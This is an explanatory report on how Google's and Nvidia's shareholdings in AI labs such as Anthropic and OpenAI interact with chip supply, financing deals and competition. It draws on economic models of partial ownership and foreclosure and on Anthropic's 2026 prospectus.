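# Google's and Nvidia's stakes in AI labs and their effects on competition and control of computing power

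## The companies, the chips and the ways of paying for them

Google and Nvidia own shares in many of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and sell those companies the chips and data-centre capacity they need. Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI models run on. Google designs a rival processor, rents out computing capacity, and trains its own Gemini models, which compete with the products of companies it partly owns. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and xAI (the maker of Grok) have all taken money from Google, Nvidia or both.

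These investments matter because computing power is scarce, and an AI developer without enough of it falls behind. A supplier that owns part of one customer has a motive to serve that customer better than others, and a supplier that also competes with its customers has a motive to keep the best chips for itself. Suppliers may not act on these motives, and a stake can just as well help a young company buy capacity that no bank would have financed. To tell these effects apart, one has to check the contracts for what the investor bought, whether it has voting rights, and what the developer promised to purchase in return.

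### Why the chips come before the customers

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability, or one founded and funded to do so. Its largest need is compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. People measure compute in chips, in money, or in gigawatts of electrical power, because electricity limits how many chips a data centre can hold. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, Anthropic said it planned to use up to one million Google chips and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity, which is roughly a kilowatt or more per chip.

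A lab has to pay to train a model before it can sell access to it. Training means running many chips in parallel, often for months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. His estimate appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency. For the report, FTC staff obtained internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the cloud companies wrote that the quality of results was by then "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources".

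Selling the model also uses compute, since every answer takes chip time (engineers call this inference), but that spending brings in revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's spending with its revenue, using the company's prospectus. During the first six months of 2025, Anthropic paid roughly two dollars for compute and infrastructure for every dollar of sales. In the first half of 2026, it spent 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion. The share fell because sales caught up with capacity that Anthropic had already committed to buy, so it would have owed much of that $9 billion even if sales had grown more slowly.

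Labs commit early because capacity takes a long time to build. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a deal for several gigawatts of Google chips, which it expected to start coming online in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). A lab in that position has to guess demand a year or more ahead, and it will turn customers away if it guesses too low or pay for idle machines if it guesses too high.

### From chip designer to lab

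Nvidia and Google design AI chips but don't manufacture them. Nvidia's main product is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which engineers first built for computer graphics and which suits AI because it performs huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Google's chip is the TPU (tensor processing unit), which was designed for AI and is now developed with Broadcom, an American chip company. Both companies rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their chips and have to order well in advance, so they, like the labs, are betting on future demand. Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to its own suppliers, stood at $390 billion in November 2026, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

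Cloud providers install the chips in data centres with power, cooling and fast networks, and rent out the computing power. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Smaller firms known as neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Nebius, buy Nvidia chips and do little except rent them out. Secwatch.observer lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius as the first to host Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. TechSpot reported that Nvidia owns shares in two of the five, CoreWeave and Nebius.

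The lab, at the end of the chain, rents computing capacity and sells subscriptions or access to its models. It cannot easily switch between chips, because CUDA, the software platform developers use to program Nvidia's GPUs, works only with Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia counted four million CUDA developers in May 2023. A lab that wants to use TPUs has to adapt its code, and its engineers have to change how they work.

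Until recently there was also a commercial barrier. In January 2025, FTC staff wrote that customers could rent Google's AI chips through its cloud but could not buy them. According to a Chinese-language transcript of Alphabet's July 2026 earnings call, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), management said it had since begun to book revenue from TPU sales, with a small amount due in 2026 and far more in 2027. Google is therefore becoming a direct competitor to Nvidia in selling hardware.

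### Two suppliers that also invest

Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, takes part in every stage of this chain except manufacturing. In Google's *Q3 earnings call* of October 2025, chief executive Sundar Pichai said Google was the only company offering a wide range of both Nvidia's GPUs and its own TPUs. This offering has helped its cloud business grow fast. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported cloud revenue up 82% and credited strong demand for AI infrastructure and services.

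According to *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, management said on the same July call that TPUs go primarily to the company's frontier AI work, and that it then balances the remaining internal and outside demand. An outside lab that rents TPUs therefore has lower priority than Google's own frontier work, except for any quantity its contract guarantees by a set date.

Alphabet buys its large strategic stakes, such as the one in Anthropic, through Google. It also finances two investment funds, GV (formerly Google Ventures), which mostly backs young companies, and CapitalG, which invests in more mature ones. Both seek financial returns much as an independent fund would, so their investments don't have to come with a chip contract.

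Nvidia's business is narrower than Google's, but it is more eager to invest in other companies. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue. Along with GPUs, Nvidia sells the networking equipment that connects them and the software that runs on them. It also publishes a family of open models called Nemotron, so it competes with the labs to a small degree. Nvidia makes smaller investments through NVentures, its venture-capital arm, and buys large stakes directly from its own balance sheet. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang, told analysts that Nvidia was also willing to help finance selected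 customers' data centres.

Google and Nvidia are both customers and competitors of each other. Google Cloud rents out Nvidia systems, and Nvidia names OpenAI among the users. OpenAI runs part of ChatGPT on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Google therefore earns revenue from Gemini's main rival by renting out hardware made by the main competitor to its own TPU chips. Customers who want to keep their data on their own premises can also run Gemini on Nvidia GPUs.

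### The financial instruments

A share is a claim on a company's value, and voting shares also let the holder vote on directors and major decisions. A supplier with 10% of a lab in non-voting shares would collect a tenth of the price if someone bought the lab, but would have no vote on the sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class N shares, which carry none but otherwise have the same economic rights. "Strategic business partners" hold most of the Class N shares. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares.

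A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed conditions. Suppose an investor lends a lab $100 million with the right to convert at $50 a share. If the shares reach $80, the investor converts the loan into 2 million shares worth $160 million. If the lab struggles, the investor is still a creditor and gets paid before shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon holds part of its Anthropic position in convertible notes, whose conversion terms are undisclosed.

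Investors can also hold money back until the lab reaches a milestone. For example, an investor might pay $200 million today and $300 million once annual sales pass $1 billion. Most of Google's 2026 pledge to Anthropic works this way, and Google can tie the later payments to revenue targets. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the targets are blacked out in the contracts, so the public cannot tell how hard they are to meet.

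Under a minimum spending commitment, a lab promises to pay a supplier at least a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. A lab that commits to $1 billion of cloud services over five years and uses $700 million still owes the other $300 million. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, put Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276 billion in total, and noted that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity.

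A cloud provider can invest in a start-up with cloud credits instead of cash. It might give the start-up $50 million of computing time in exchange for shares, and the start-up can spend the credits only with that provider. The deal costs the provider less than $50 million, because the credits are valued at the selling price of the computing time, while the provider pays only to run the machines.

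Vendor financing is money that a supplier lends to or invests in a customer, who then buys from that supplier. For example, a chipmaker might invest $100 million in a lab and sell it $80 million of chips. In an unusually pure case, according to Rijo, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent, at 9% interest in normal conditions. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, so $1 billion of notes becomes about $1.09 billion after a year. A supplier can also guarantee a customer's debt, promising to repay the lenders if the customer fails to. Osmonbekov put Nvidia's guarantees at $118 billion, nearly all of it for one data-centre project in Ohio.

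A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that holds particular assets and debts. Investors might put $100 million into one, and it then borrows $900 million, buys GPUs and rents them to a lab. The lab can use the chips without putting the loan on its books, and if the lab stops paying rent, the lenders can seize the chips.

### Profit, influence and supply

An investor can get a share of the profits, a say in decisions, or a contract to supply the lab. Deals often combine these, but they don't have to. Google's shares in Anthropic give it a claim on profits but no ordinary vote. An investor can also have influence without voting shares. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and FTC staff found at least one partnership that gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

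An ordinary venture-capital fund has nothing to sell to a start-up, so it makes money only if its shares gain value, and it asks for board seats and votes to protect them. A strategic investor (one with a business interest in the company beyond the return on its shares) can also make money by selling to the start-up. If a chipmaker with Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% invests $1 billion in a lab that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the $1 billion comes back as revenue, and the chips cost about $250 million to make. The chipmaker then owns $1 billion of the lab's stock for a net outlay of about $250 million.

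This calculation assumes the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If other buyers were waiting, the chipmaker could have sold the chips to them and kept its $1 billion, so the stake cost full price. Supply contracts therefore explain strategic investment best when the supplier doubts future demand or fears that the lab will choose a competitor's chips. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, pointed to a further risk, telling Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because a slump in AI spending would hurt both its sales and the value of its shareholdings.

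At least one cloud company said publicly that its investments and its cloud contracts were separate matters, handled by separate teams. But in internal documents read by FTC staff, several companies appeared to treat the two as linked, and one listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Another reasoned that it had little to lose, because it could resell any capacity it built for the lab or use it internally. This helps to explain why suppliers finance labs when banks hesitate, since a cloud provider can make use of repossessed chips more easily than a bank can.

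A supply contract can also give the supplier influence over a lab. A lab that needs chips to arrive on time for its next model has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the supplier, whether or not it has voting rights in the lab.

The cases in the table differ in which of these the investor obtained. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Ineffable Intelligence are young labs whose founders left senior research posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Groq designs chips for running models, and Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, and Nvidia has agreed to buy it outright. Nvidia's 2025 agreement with OpenAI was for at least 10 gigawatts of systems. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026, now rents out computing power as well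 as using it, and Anthropic is one of its customers.

| Investor | Lab or company | Type of stake | Compute attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | Non-voting shares, with further money released at milestones | Google TPUs, partly through Broadcom |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Minority stake | Agreement for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Minority stake | Nvidia systems on Microsoft Azure |
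| Nvidia and Google | xAI and SpaceX | Minority stakes | Nvidia GPUs; SpaceX also rents capacity to others |
| Nvidia and Alphabet | Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Ineffable Intelligence | Minority stakes, in a mix that differs by lab | Differs by lab; Thinking Machines uses Nvidia systems on Google Cloud |
| Nvidia | Groq | Technology licence and hiring | None; Nvidia gains chip technology |
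| Nvidia | Hugging Face | Agreed purchase of the whole company | None; Nvidia gains a platform for sharing models |

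## What economic theory predicts when a supplier or rival owns part of a company

Google and Nvidia own minority stakes in most of the labs they have backed, and some of those stakes carry no votes. Economists have found several ways in which even a non-voting stake can affect competition, because owning part of another company changes the owner's own incentives.

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguishes financial interest, which is a right to part of a company's profits, from corporate control, which is the ability to affect its decisions. An investor can have a financial interest without control, as Google does with its non-voting shares in Anthropic. Financial interest changes how the investor behaves, while control changes how the partly owned company behaves.

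### A stake in a rival

When a company raises its price, some customers leave, and usually the company simply loses the profit on them. If it owns part of a rival, some of that profit comes back. Suppose that a fraction D of the departing customers goes to the rival, that the rival earns a margin m on each (the price minus the cost of serving the customer), and that the investor owns a share s of the rival. The investor maximises its own profit plus s times the rival's, so each lost customer returns on average

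s × D × m.

In a hypothetical example, an investor owns 14% of a rival, 30% of the customers the investor loses go to that rival, and the rival earns a margin of $50 on each. The investor then recovers an average of $2.10 per lost customer (0.14 × 0.30 × $50). If it owned the whole rival, it would recover $15.

The $2.10 works like an increase in the cost of serving a customer, because the investor gives it up whenever a customer stays. A company facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of a cost increase, so a silent 14% stake would lead the investor to raise its price by about $1.05. After a full merger, the increase would be $7.50, and the merged company would have a similar reason to raise the rival's price.

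Control can reverse that ranking, because a partial owner with full control of a rival can hurt customers more than a merger would. Suppose the investor keeps its 14% stake but can also set the rival's price, and both companies earn $50 per customer. Each customer who leaves because of a price increase costs the rival $50, of which the investor bears $7. If 30% of those customers switch to the investor, it gains an average of $15 per lost customer, for a net gain of $8. An owner of the whole rival would bear the full $50 loss for the same $15 gain, so it would be far more careful about raising the price.

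That case is extreme, because the owners of the other 86% would object. It is harder to say how much control a given stake brings in practice. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, O'Brien (2019) wrote that how ownership translates into control was unsettled, and criticised empirical work on ownership for being poorly tied to theory.

The model fits Google much better than Nvidia, because Gemini competes directly with Claude, while Nvidia competes with the labs only slightly, through Nemotron. Google also sells computing power to Anthropic, so it can earn a margin on chips as well when a customer moves from Gemini to Claude. If that margin were $10 per customer, Google would recover 0.30 × ($7 + $10) = $5.10 per lost Gemini customer, including $3 from the supply contract. A supply contract can therefore weaken competition even if the supplier owns no shares in the lab. This does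 not happen while the lab's spending is below its minimum commitment, because the lab then owes Google the same amount with or without the extra customer.

### A supplier's stake in a customer

A supplier can harm its customers' rivals more directly, by refusing to sell to them or by offering them worse terms. Economists call this foreclosure. Levy, Spiegel and Gilo (2018), in *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*, model two competing buyers and several suppliers, one of which owns part of one buyer. If that supplier refuses to serve the other buyer, it loses an amount L, mostly the margin on the lost sales. The buyer it partly owns gains an amount G, because its rival now has a worse product. The supplier receives only its share s of that gain, so refusing pays only if

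s × G ≥ L.

Suppose a chipmaker owns part of lab A and is considering whether to stop selling to lab B. Doing so would gain lab A $12 billion and cost the chipmaker $4 billion (both figures are invented). With a 14% stake in lab A, the chipmaker's share of the gain would be $1.68 billion, less than its $4 billion loss, so it would keep selling to lab B. If it owned all of lab A, it would receive the full $12 billion and cut lab B off. The break-even stake is 4 ÷ 12, or one third. In this model, a minority stake in a customer gives a supplier less reason to cut off that customer's rivals than a merger would, because the supplier bears the whole loss while other shareholders take most of the gain.

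G is also smaller than it may look, because part of lab A's gain would go to its suppliers. Levy and colleagues point out that each input becomes more valuable to the favoured buyer once its rival is weaker, so suppliers can charge that buyer more. The supplier that refused to sell can also charge lab A more, which makes L slightly smaller than the lost margin.

The supplier may not want to buy the stake. If thousands of small shareholders own lab A and expect foreclosure to raise its value, each will hold out for a price that already includes the gain. The supplier then makes nothing on the shares and still loses $4 billion. If one shareholder controls the lab, the supplier can negotiate a deal with them, and foreclosure pays if that shareholder's stake times G is at least L. A young lab run by a few founders and backed by a few large funds is closer to the second case.

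The incentives are reversed when a customer owns part of its supplier. If lab A controlled the chipmaker with a 20% stake, it would bear only $0.8 billion of the $4 billion loss and keep the whole $12 billion gain. Levy and colleagues conclude that partial ownership makes foreclosure easier in this case. No lab controls Nvidia or Google, but Hunold and Schluetter show that a supplier's stake in a customer can have similar effects if the supplier gains influence over the customer, because the customer then behaves as if it owned part of the supplier. A lab under Nvidia's influence, for example, might turn down a cheaper chip from another designer.

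A supplier with influence over a lab may also take profit out of it through the prices it charges, a practice known as tunnelling. *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* finds that the motive for foreclosure can be stronger than under a merger, equally strong or weaker, depending on how far the law protects other shareholders and regulates prices between the two companies. In the example above, suppose that a chipmaker with 14% of lab A could take a quarter of the lab's $12 billion gain by charging it more for chips. It would collect $3 billion through the higher prices and $1.26 billion as its share of the remaining $9 billion. The total of $4.26 billion exceeds its $4 billion loss, so the size of the stake alone is a poor guide to the motive for foreclosure.

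Levy and colleagues also assume that the supplier announces its refusal and can't go back on it. Otherwise it would be tempted to sell to lab B later, which would spoil lab A's gain. A chipmaker with idle factories would find such a promise hard to keep, but one that has sold everything it can make has no chips left to offer lab B.

Most of the evidence comes from older industries and from companies that owned or controlled the other business. Levy and colleagues cite several studies of American cable television that found that cable companies with their own channels tended to exclude channels they didn't own. They also cite a study that points the other way, which found that the share price of the Chicago Northwestern railway rose when another railway, Union Pacific, looked more likely to gain control of it through a partial stake. If investors had expected Union Pacific to use that control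 to shut out its competitors, the price should have fallen.

### When chips are scarce

The $4 billion loss in the example assumes that the chipmaker has spare capacity. Suppose lab B had ordered $8 billion of chips, on which the chipmaker would earn $4 billion. If the chipmaker turns down the order and its factory stands idle, the chipmaker loses that $4 billion. In a shortage, it sells the same chips to the next buyer at the same price and loses nothing. If the next buyer paid 2% less, the loss, L, would be $160 million, and the break-even stake would drop from one third to about 1.3%.

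A supplier can also favor a lab it partly owns while still selling to that lab's rivals. Suppose that delivering chips to lab A three months before lab B would raise lab A's profit by $500 million. A chipmaker with a 14% stake in lab A would have a $70 million share of that profit, and changing the delivery order would cost it nothing. The stake is far too small to justify giving up sales, but it could be reason enough to serve lab A first.

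Two older papers on full mergers support this reasoning. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) describes a case called "scarce supplies", in which a supplier and a buyer merge so that the supplier sends its limited output to its partner. The other buyer's profit falls, and it may leave the market. *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance* (Bolton and Whinston, 1993) finds that when buyers compete for limited inputs, integration makes supply more secure for the buyer that integrates but can make it less secure for the others. Neither paper deals with small stakes, but the closer the loss L is to zero, the less of the gain the supplier needs to own, so a small stake may be enough.

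A queue forms only if the supplier charges less than some buyers would pay. If Nvidia auctioned its chips, favouring lab A over the highest bidder would cost Nvidia the difference between their bids, so L would be positive again.

Favouring one lab can also lose the supplier business after the shortage ends. A neglected lab has a reason to rewrite its software for another company's chips, and it may not come back. If lab B moved a tenth of its later purchases elsewhere, the chipmaker would lose $400 million a year on a customer worth $4 billion a year, several times the $70 million it gained by favouring lab A. During the shortage, other buyers would take the chips lab B no longer bought, so a supplier that expects years of scarcity has less to fear from losing a customer than one that expects a glut.

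It is debatable which of these describes the market in late 2026. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reported in September that supply of Nvidia's products could fall roughly $100 billion short of demand in the following year. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Interim CEO Says Hyperscalers Still Want More Computing Capacity* (2026), Colette Kress said in November that the largest cloud companies still wanted more computing capacity. Both accounts rest largely on statements by Nvidia executives, who have an interest in buyers believing that chips are scarce. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* mentioned growing questions about a possible glut in 2027. It also reported that Jensen Huang, as chief executive, always closely watched how Nvidia divided chips among its cloud customers. Huang evidently had choices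 to make, but we can't tell from this whether Nvidia's shareholdings influenced them. Because these chips go to cloud companies first, an Nvidia decision to favour a lab helps that lab only if the cloud company passes the chips on.

Hart and Tirole describe a second case, "scarce needs", in which suppliers have more to sell than buyers want. A supplier then joins with a buyer to secure its purchases, and competing suppliers lose the business. Nvidia's stakes in labs could therefore threaten other labs while chips are short, but threaten other chip designers, including Google, once chips are plentiful.

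### Stakes in several labs at once

Google and Nvidia have each invested in several labs that compete with one another, and Jing, writing in ProMarket, describes the industry's cross-investments as a knot. A supplier that owns part of two competing labs loses money on its shares in one if it harms that lab. In an invented example, a supplier owns 14% of lab A and 10% of lab B, and cutting off lab B would give lab A $12 billion while costing lab B $15 billion. The supplier would gain $1.68 billion on its stake in lab A and lose $1.5 billion on its stake in lab B. Even in a shortage, with L at zero, it would be only $0.18 billion ahead. More generally, an investor with equal stakes in both labs gains only if their combined profit rises.

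The same reasoning gives a less obvious result for Google, which owns all of Gemini. Suppose withholding TPUs from Anthropic would raise Gemini's profit by $5 billion, cost Google $4 billion in lost sales and reduce Anthropic's value by $15 billion. Without a stake, Google would gain $1 billion. With 14% of Anthropic, it would also lose $2.1 billion on its shares, for a net loss of $1.1 billion, so the stake would protect Anthropic's supply. In a shortage, Google could sell the TPUs to other customers instead, so it would lose no sales and gain $2.9 billion despite the stake. A contract guaranteeing a quantity by a set date would then protect Anthropic better than Google's stake.

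An investor that cares about the labs' combined profit may also want them to compete less. Suppose a price cut by lab A would raise its profit by $3 billion and reduce lab B's by $5 billion. An investor with 10% of each would lose $0.2 billion, so it might use a board seat to argue against the cut, or decline to fund it. A chip supplier with the same stakes has a reason to welcome the cut, though, because people use AI more when it is cheaper, and that sells more chips. An extra $1 billion of chip margin would turn its $0.2 billion loss into a gain of $0.8 billion. In a chip shortage, the supplier has no extra chips to sell, so it has the same incentives as an ordinary investor in both labs.

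Leccese (2025), in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, studies what a venture capitalist does after funding two competing start-ups. In Leccese's model, a start-up that succeeds alone is worth more to the investor than one that succeeds alongside its rival. The investor can help both, for instance by arranging exchanges of know-how, help only one, do nothing, or stop backing one of them. Suppose that a lone success is worth $10 billion to the investor, that two successes are worth $1 billion each because the companies compete so hard, and that help raises a start-up's chance of success by ten percentage points. The investor's expected return in this invented case is:

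| Investor's choice | Each start-up has a 20% chance | Each start-up has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Help both | $4.38bn | $5.18bn |
| Help one | $3.92bn | $5.44bn |
| Help neither | $3.28bn | $5.52bn |
| Stop backing one, without helping the other | $2.00bn | $6.00bn |

The investor does best by helping both start-ups when each is unlikely to succeed, because it wants at least one success. If both are strong, it does best by dropping one, since a second success would destroy most of the value of the first. Leccese adds that venture capitalists usually hold minority stakes and often can't close a company down, but they can signal to others that it is in trouble by refusing it more money.

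Leccese tested the model on start-up investments from 2008 to 2021. After their investor funded a competitor, start-ups did worse than those that shared no investor with a competitor. The start-ups funded second raised at least 48% more venture capital than that same comparison group, partly because investors had learned about the market from their first investment and chose better the second time. When the two investments came close together, both start-ups benefited. These were ordinary venture investors that didn't sell chips, so the effect may differ in size for Nvidia and Google. If the pattern does hold for them, later deals pose the greatest risk to the labs they funded first.

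An investor may also misuse confidential information. Leccese mentions a lawsuit in which Alarm.com accused its investor, ABS Capital Partners, of doing this after ABS also invested in a direct competitor. Even without shares, a chip supplier can tell from a lab's orders roughly when it will train its next model and how large that model may be. A shareholder may also see budgets and product plans. If this information reaches a competing lab, or Google's Gemini team, the first lab loses part of its lead. Even if nothing leaks, labs may compete less aggressively when they know a shared investor sees all their plans.

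### What a stake can do for a lab

Hellmann's *A theory of strategic venture investing* (2002) models a start-up's choice between an independent venture capitalist and a strategic investor, which has business interests of its own. If the start-up complements the strategic investor's business, so that the success of one helps the other, it should take the strategic investor's money. If it is a mild substitute, taking a little business from the strategic investor, it does better with an independent venture capitalist. If it is a strong substitute, it does best when an independent investor leads and the strategic one invests passively alongside. Because a contract can't specify how much help an investor must give, an investor whose own products are at risk may give too little.

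Nvidia is close to a pure complement for a lab that uses its chips. Google is a complement when it rents out TPUs and a substitute when it sells Gemini. Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic look similar to the passive co-investment that Hellmann recommends for strong substitutes, though Google may have had other reasons for accepting them. Hellmann's model also explains why strategic investors often pay more for shares than independent ones do. *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* (2007) found that start-ups got higher valuations from corporate investors that competed with them, and attributed this to the greater risk that a competitor would act against the start-up.

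**Funding new entrants.** A new lab might need $2 billion when its expected profits are worth only $1.8 billion. An independent investor would refuse to fund it, but a chipmaker that would also earn $500 million on the lab's orders values the project at $2.3 billion and may pay for it. Customers then have one more lab to choose from. But the $500 million counts only if the chips would otherwise go unsold. In a shortage, when the danger of unfair rationing is greatest, the chipmaker could sell them to someone else, so it has no more reason than other investors to fund the lab.

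A supplier's stake has a drawback even when chips are plentiful. In *Strategic versus Financial Investors*, Arping and Falconieri (2009) argue that a strategic investor gains more from a founder's hard work than a financial investor does, but finds it harder to threaten to end a failing project. A chipmaker might keep a weak lab alive to avoid losing a customer.

**Protection after a large commitment.** Suppose a cloud provider spends $3 billion on a data centre for one lab, which has promised to pay $4 billion. Nobody else would pay more than $2 billion for the site. Once it is built, the lab can threaten to leave unless the provider lowers the price, and a provider that foresees this won't build. Similarly, once a lab has rewritten its software for one company's chips, that company can demand a higher price. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Hart and Tirole leave it out of their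 formal model, but say that a merger that solves it will increase competition and lower prices.

A small stake does little to solve the hold-up problem. If the lab forced the price down by $1 billion, a provider that owned 14% of the lab would get back $140 million through its shares and still lose $860 million. A minimum spending commitment protects the provider far better, and a guaranteed price does the same for the lab. The risk of hold-up is therefore a good reason to sign long contracts, and sometimes to merge, but a weak reason to buy a small stake.

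Chip suppliers can plan capacity better if labs share their plans, because suppliers have to order long before they know what labs will need. Suppose a lab is equally likely to need one data centre or two, and each costs $10 billion and brings in $15 billion if used. A supplier that doesn't know how many the lab will need won't build the second, because it would spend $10 billion for an expected $7.5 billion. If the lab shares its plans, the supplier can build the second only when the lab needs it. The supplier then gains $5 billion half the time, so the information is worth $2.5 billion on average, and the lab gets the capacity it needs.

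Labs have a reason to exaggerate their needs, because the supplier pays if a building sits empty. A spending commitment makes exaggeration expensive, and a supplier can obtain one without owning shares. Confidence about future orders also affects companies earlier in the supply chain. Nvidia (2026) said in November that new agreements with the component makers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics would support additional capacity for substrates, the layers that connect a chip to its circuit board. Extra capacity helps every lab, including those in which Nvidia has no stake, because it shortens the wait for chips.

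### Facts that would separate harm from benefit

Some facts that seem to show a supplier favouring a lab are also consistent with ordinary investment. A funded lab will probably grow faster than its competitors whether its supplier favours it or only provides money it can use well. The supplier may also pay a high price for its shares in either case. Comparing labs with and without the supplier as a shareholder, before and after the investment, would provide more useful evidence.

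| What to check | Suggests harm | Suggests benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates for similar orders | The funded lab moves ahead after the investment | Dates follow order size, order date and advance payment |
| Prices and contract terms | Labs without the investor pay more for the same capacity | Any buyer with the same volume gets the same price |
| Total capacity | The supplier moves existing chips from one lab to another | The supplier builds more than it had planned |
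| Other sources of money | The lab had similar offers from independent investors | Banks and independent funds had refused |
| The lab's choice of chips | It drops other suppliers whose chips are cheaper for its work | It keeps buying from several suppliers |
| Access to confidential plans | Staff who allocate chips or build competing models can see them | Separate teams handle them, and records show who had access |

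Delivery dates would be the most telling evidence, but they are hard to compare fairly because a funded lab often places the largest order and commits earliest. A supplier with no shares in any customer would also put such a lab near the front. For Nvidia, an investigator would need the cloud companies' records as well as Nvidia's own. Hart and Tirole's recommendation helps narrow the search. They advise competition authorities to look especially closely when the companies involved are large or efficient and when the supplier previously sold a lot to outsiders, because those outsiders have the most to lose.

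If chips become plentiful in 2027, the rationing argument can be tested further. If the argument is right, any advantage funded labs have in delivery dates should shrink, because favouring them would again lose the supplier sales. If the advantage persists, larger orders or better forecasts are a more likely explanation. Under the "scarce needs" argument, investigators should then check whether labs in which Nvidia owns shares keep buying its chips after a competitor offers them a better deal.

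## Google and Anthropic: shares, loans and chip contracts

Google's deals with Anthropic are the easiest of these cases to study because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company to investors, before it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Google owned 13.4% of the company after the listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*), and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. Google also sells Gemini to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants for Claude.

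### The early rounds and the 2026 pledge

Google began investing in Anthropic in 2023, but the size of its stake became public only in 2025, when The New York Times saw court documents. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that Google had by then invested more than $3 billion, owned 14% of Anthropic, and was due to invest another $750 million through convertible debt. Google had no voting rights, no board seat, and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Microsoft's observer at OpenAI gave it closer access to that lab than Google had to Anthropic.

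In March 2026 the two companies signed a much larger agreement, which became public in April. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares, which usually get paid before ordinary shares if a company fails. These shares also had no votes. According to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), the price valued Anthropic at $350 billion, the same as in its February funding round. At that valuation, Google bought a little under 3% of the company.

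By the end of May, other investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Strategic investors often pay more for shares than independent ones do, but Google seems to have paid less. Anthropic may have accepted a lower price because it badly wanted the computing capacity that came with the money. Particle's *Google Pledges Up to $40 Billion for Anthropic* put that capacity at roughly 5 gigawatts over five years.

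### Where the $40 billion went

The press described the April deal as a $40 billion pledge, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion to follow if Anthropic met performance targets. In Anthropic's prospectus, Zinner found the $10 billion share purchase but only up to $20 billion of further financing, which leaves $10 billion of the pledge unexplained.

The missing money most likely went into Series H, the $65 billion funding round Anthropic announced in May. Google put several billion dollars into that round as part of its earlier commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* counts $15 billion of previously committed money from cloud companies in the same round.

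Amazon's figures suggest the same conclusion. Amazon pledged up to $25 billion in April, but the prospectus accounts for $5 billion of purchased shares and $15 billion still to come, so there is a gap here too, of $5 billion. The two gaps total $15 billion. Lichtenberg's estimate that Google had invested about $23 billion before the listing is also consistent with this, since it roughly equals the early $3 billion plus two payments of $10 billion.

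| Part of Google's $40 billion pledge | Amount | Position after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares at a $350 billion valuation | $10 billion | Paid in spring 2026 |
| Series H (inferred from the gap) | About $10 billion | Paid by the summer |
| Shares bought at the listing price | About $10 billion | Paid on November 20 |
| Further financing | Up to $10 billion | Available on conditions until December 2030 |

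Anthropic can draw on the further financing when it chooses, subject to conditions. Its revenue over the preceding twelve months must reach set targets, which the company says it has exceeded in the past, and it must meet conditions under certain compute agreements with other companies. If revenue falls short, Google can defer the part of the financing that depends on the targets.

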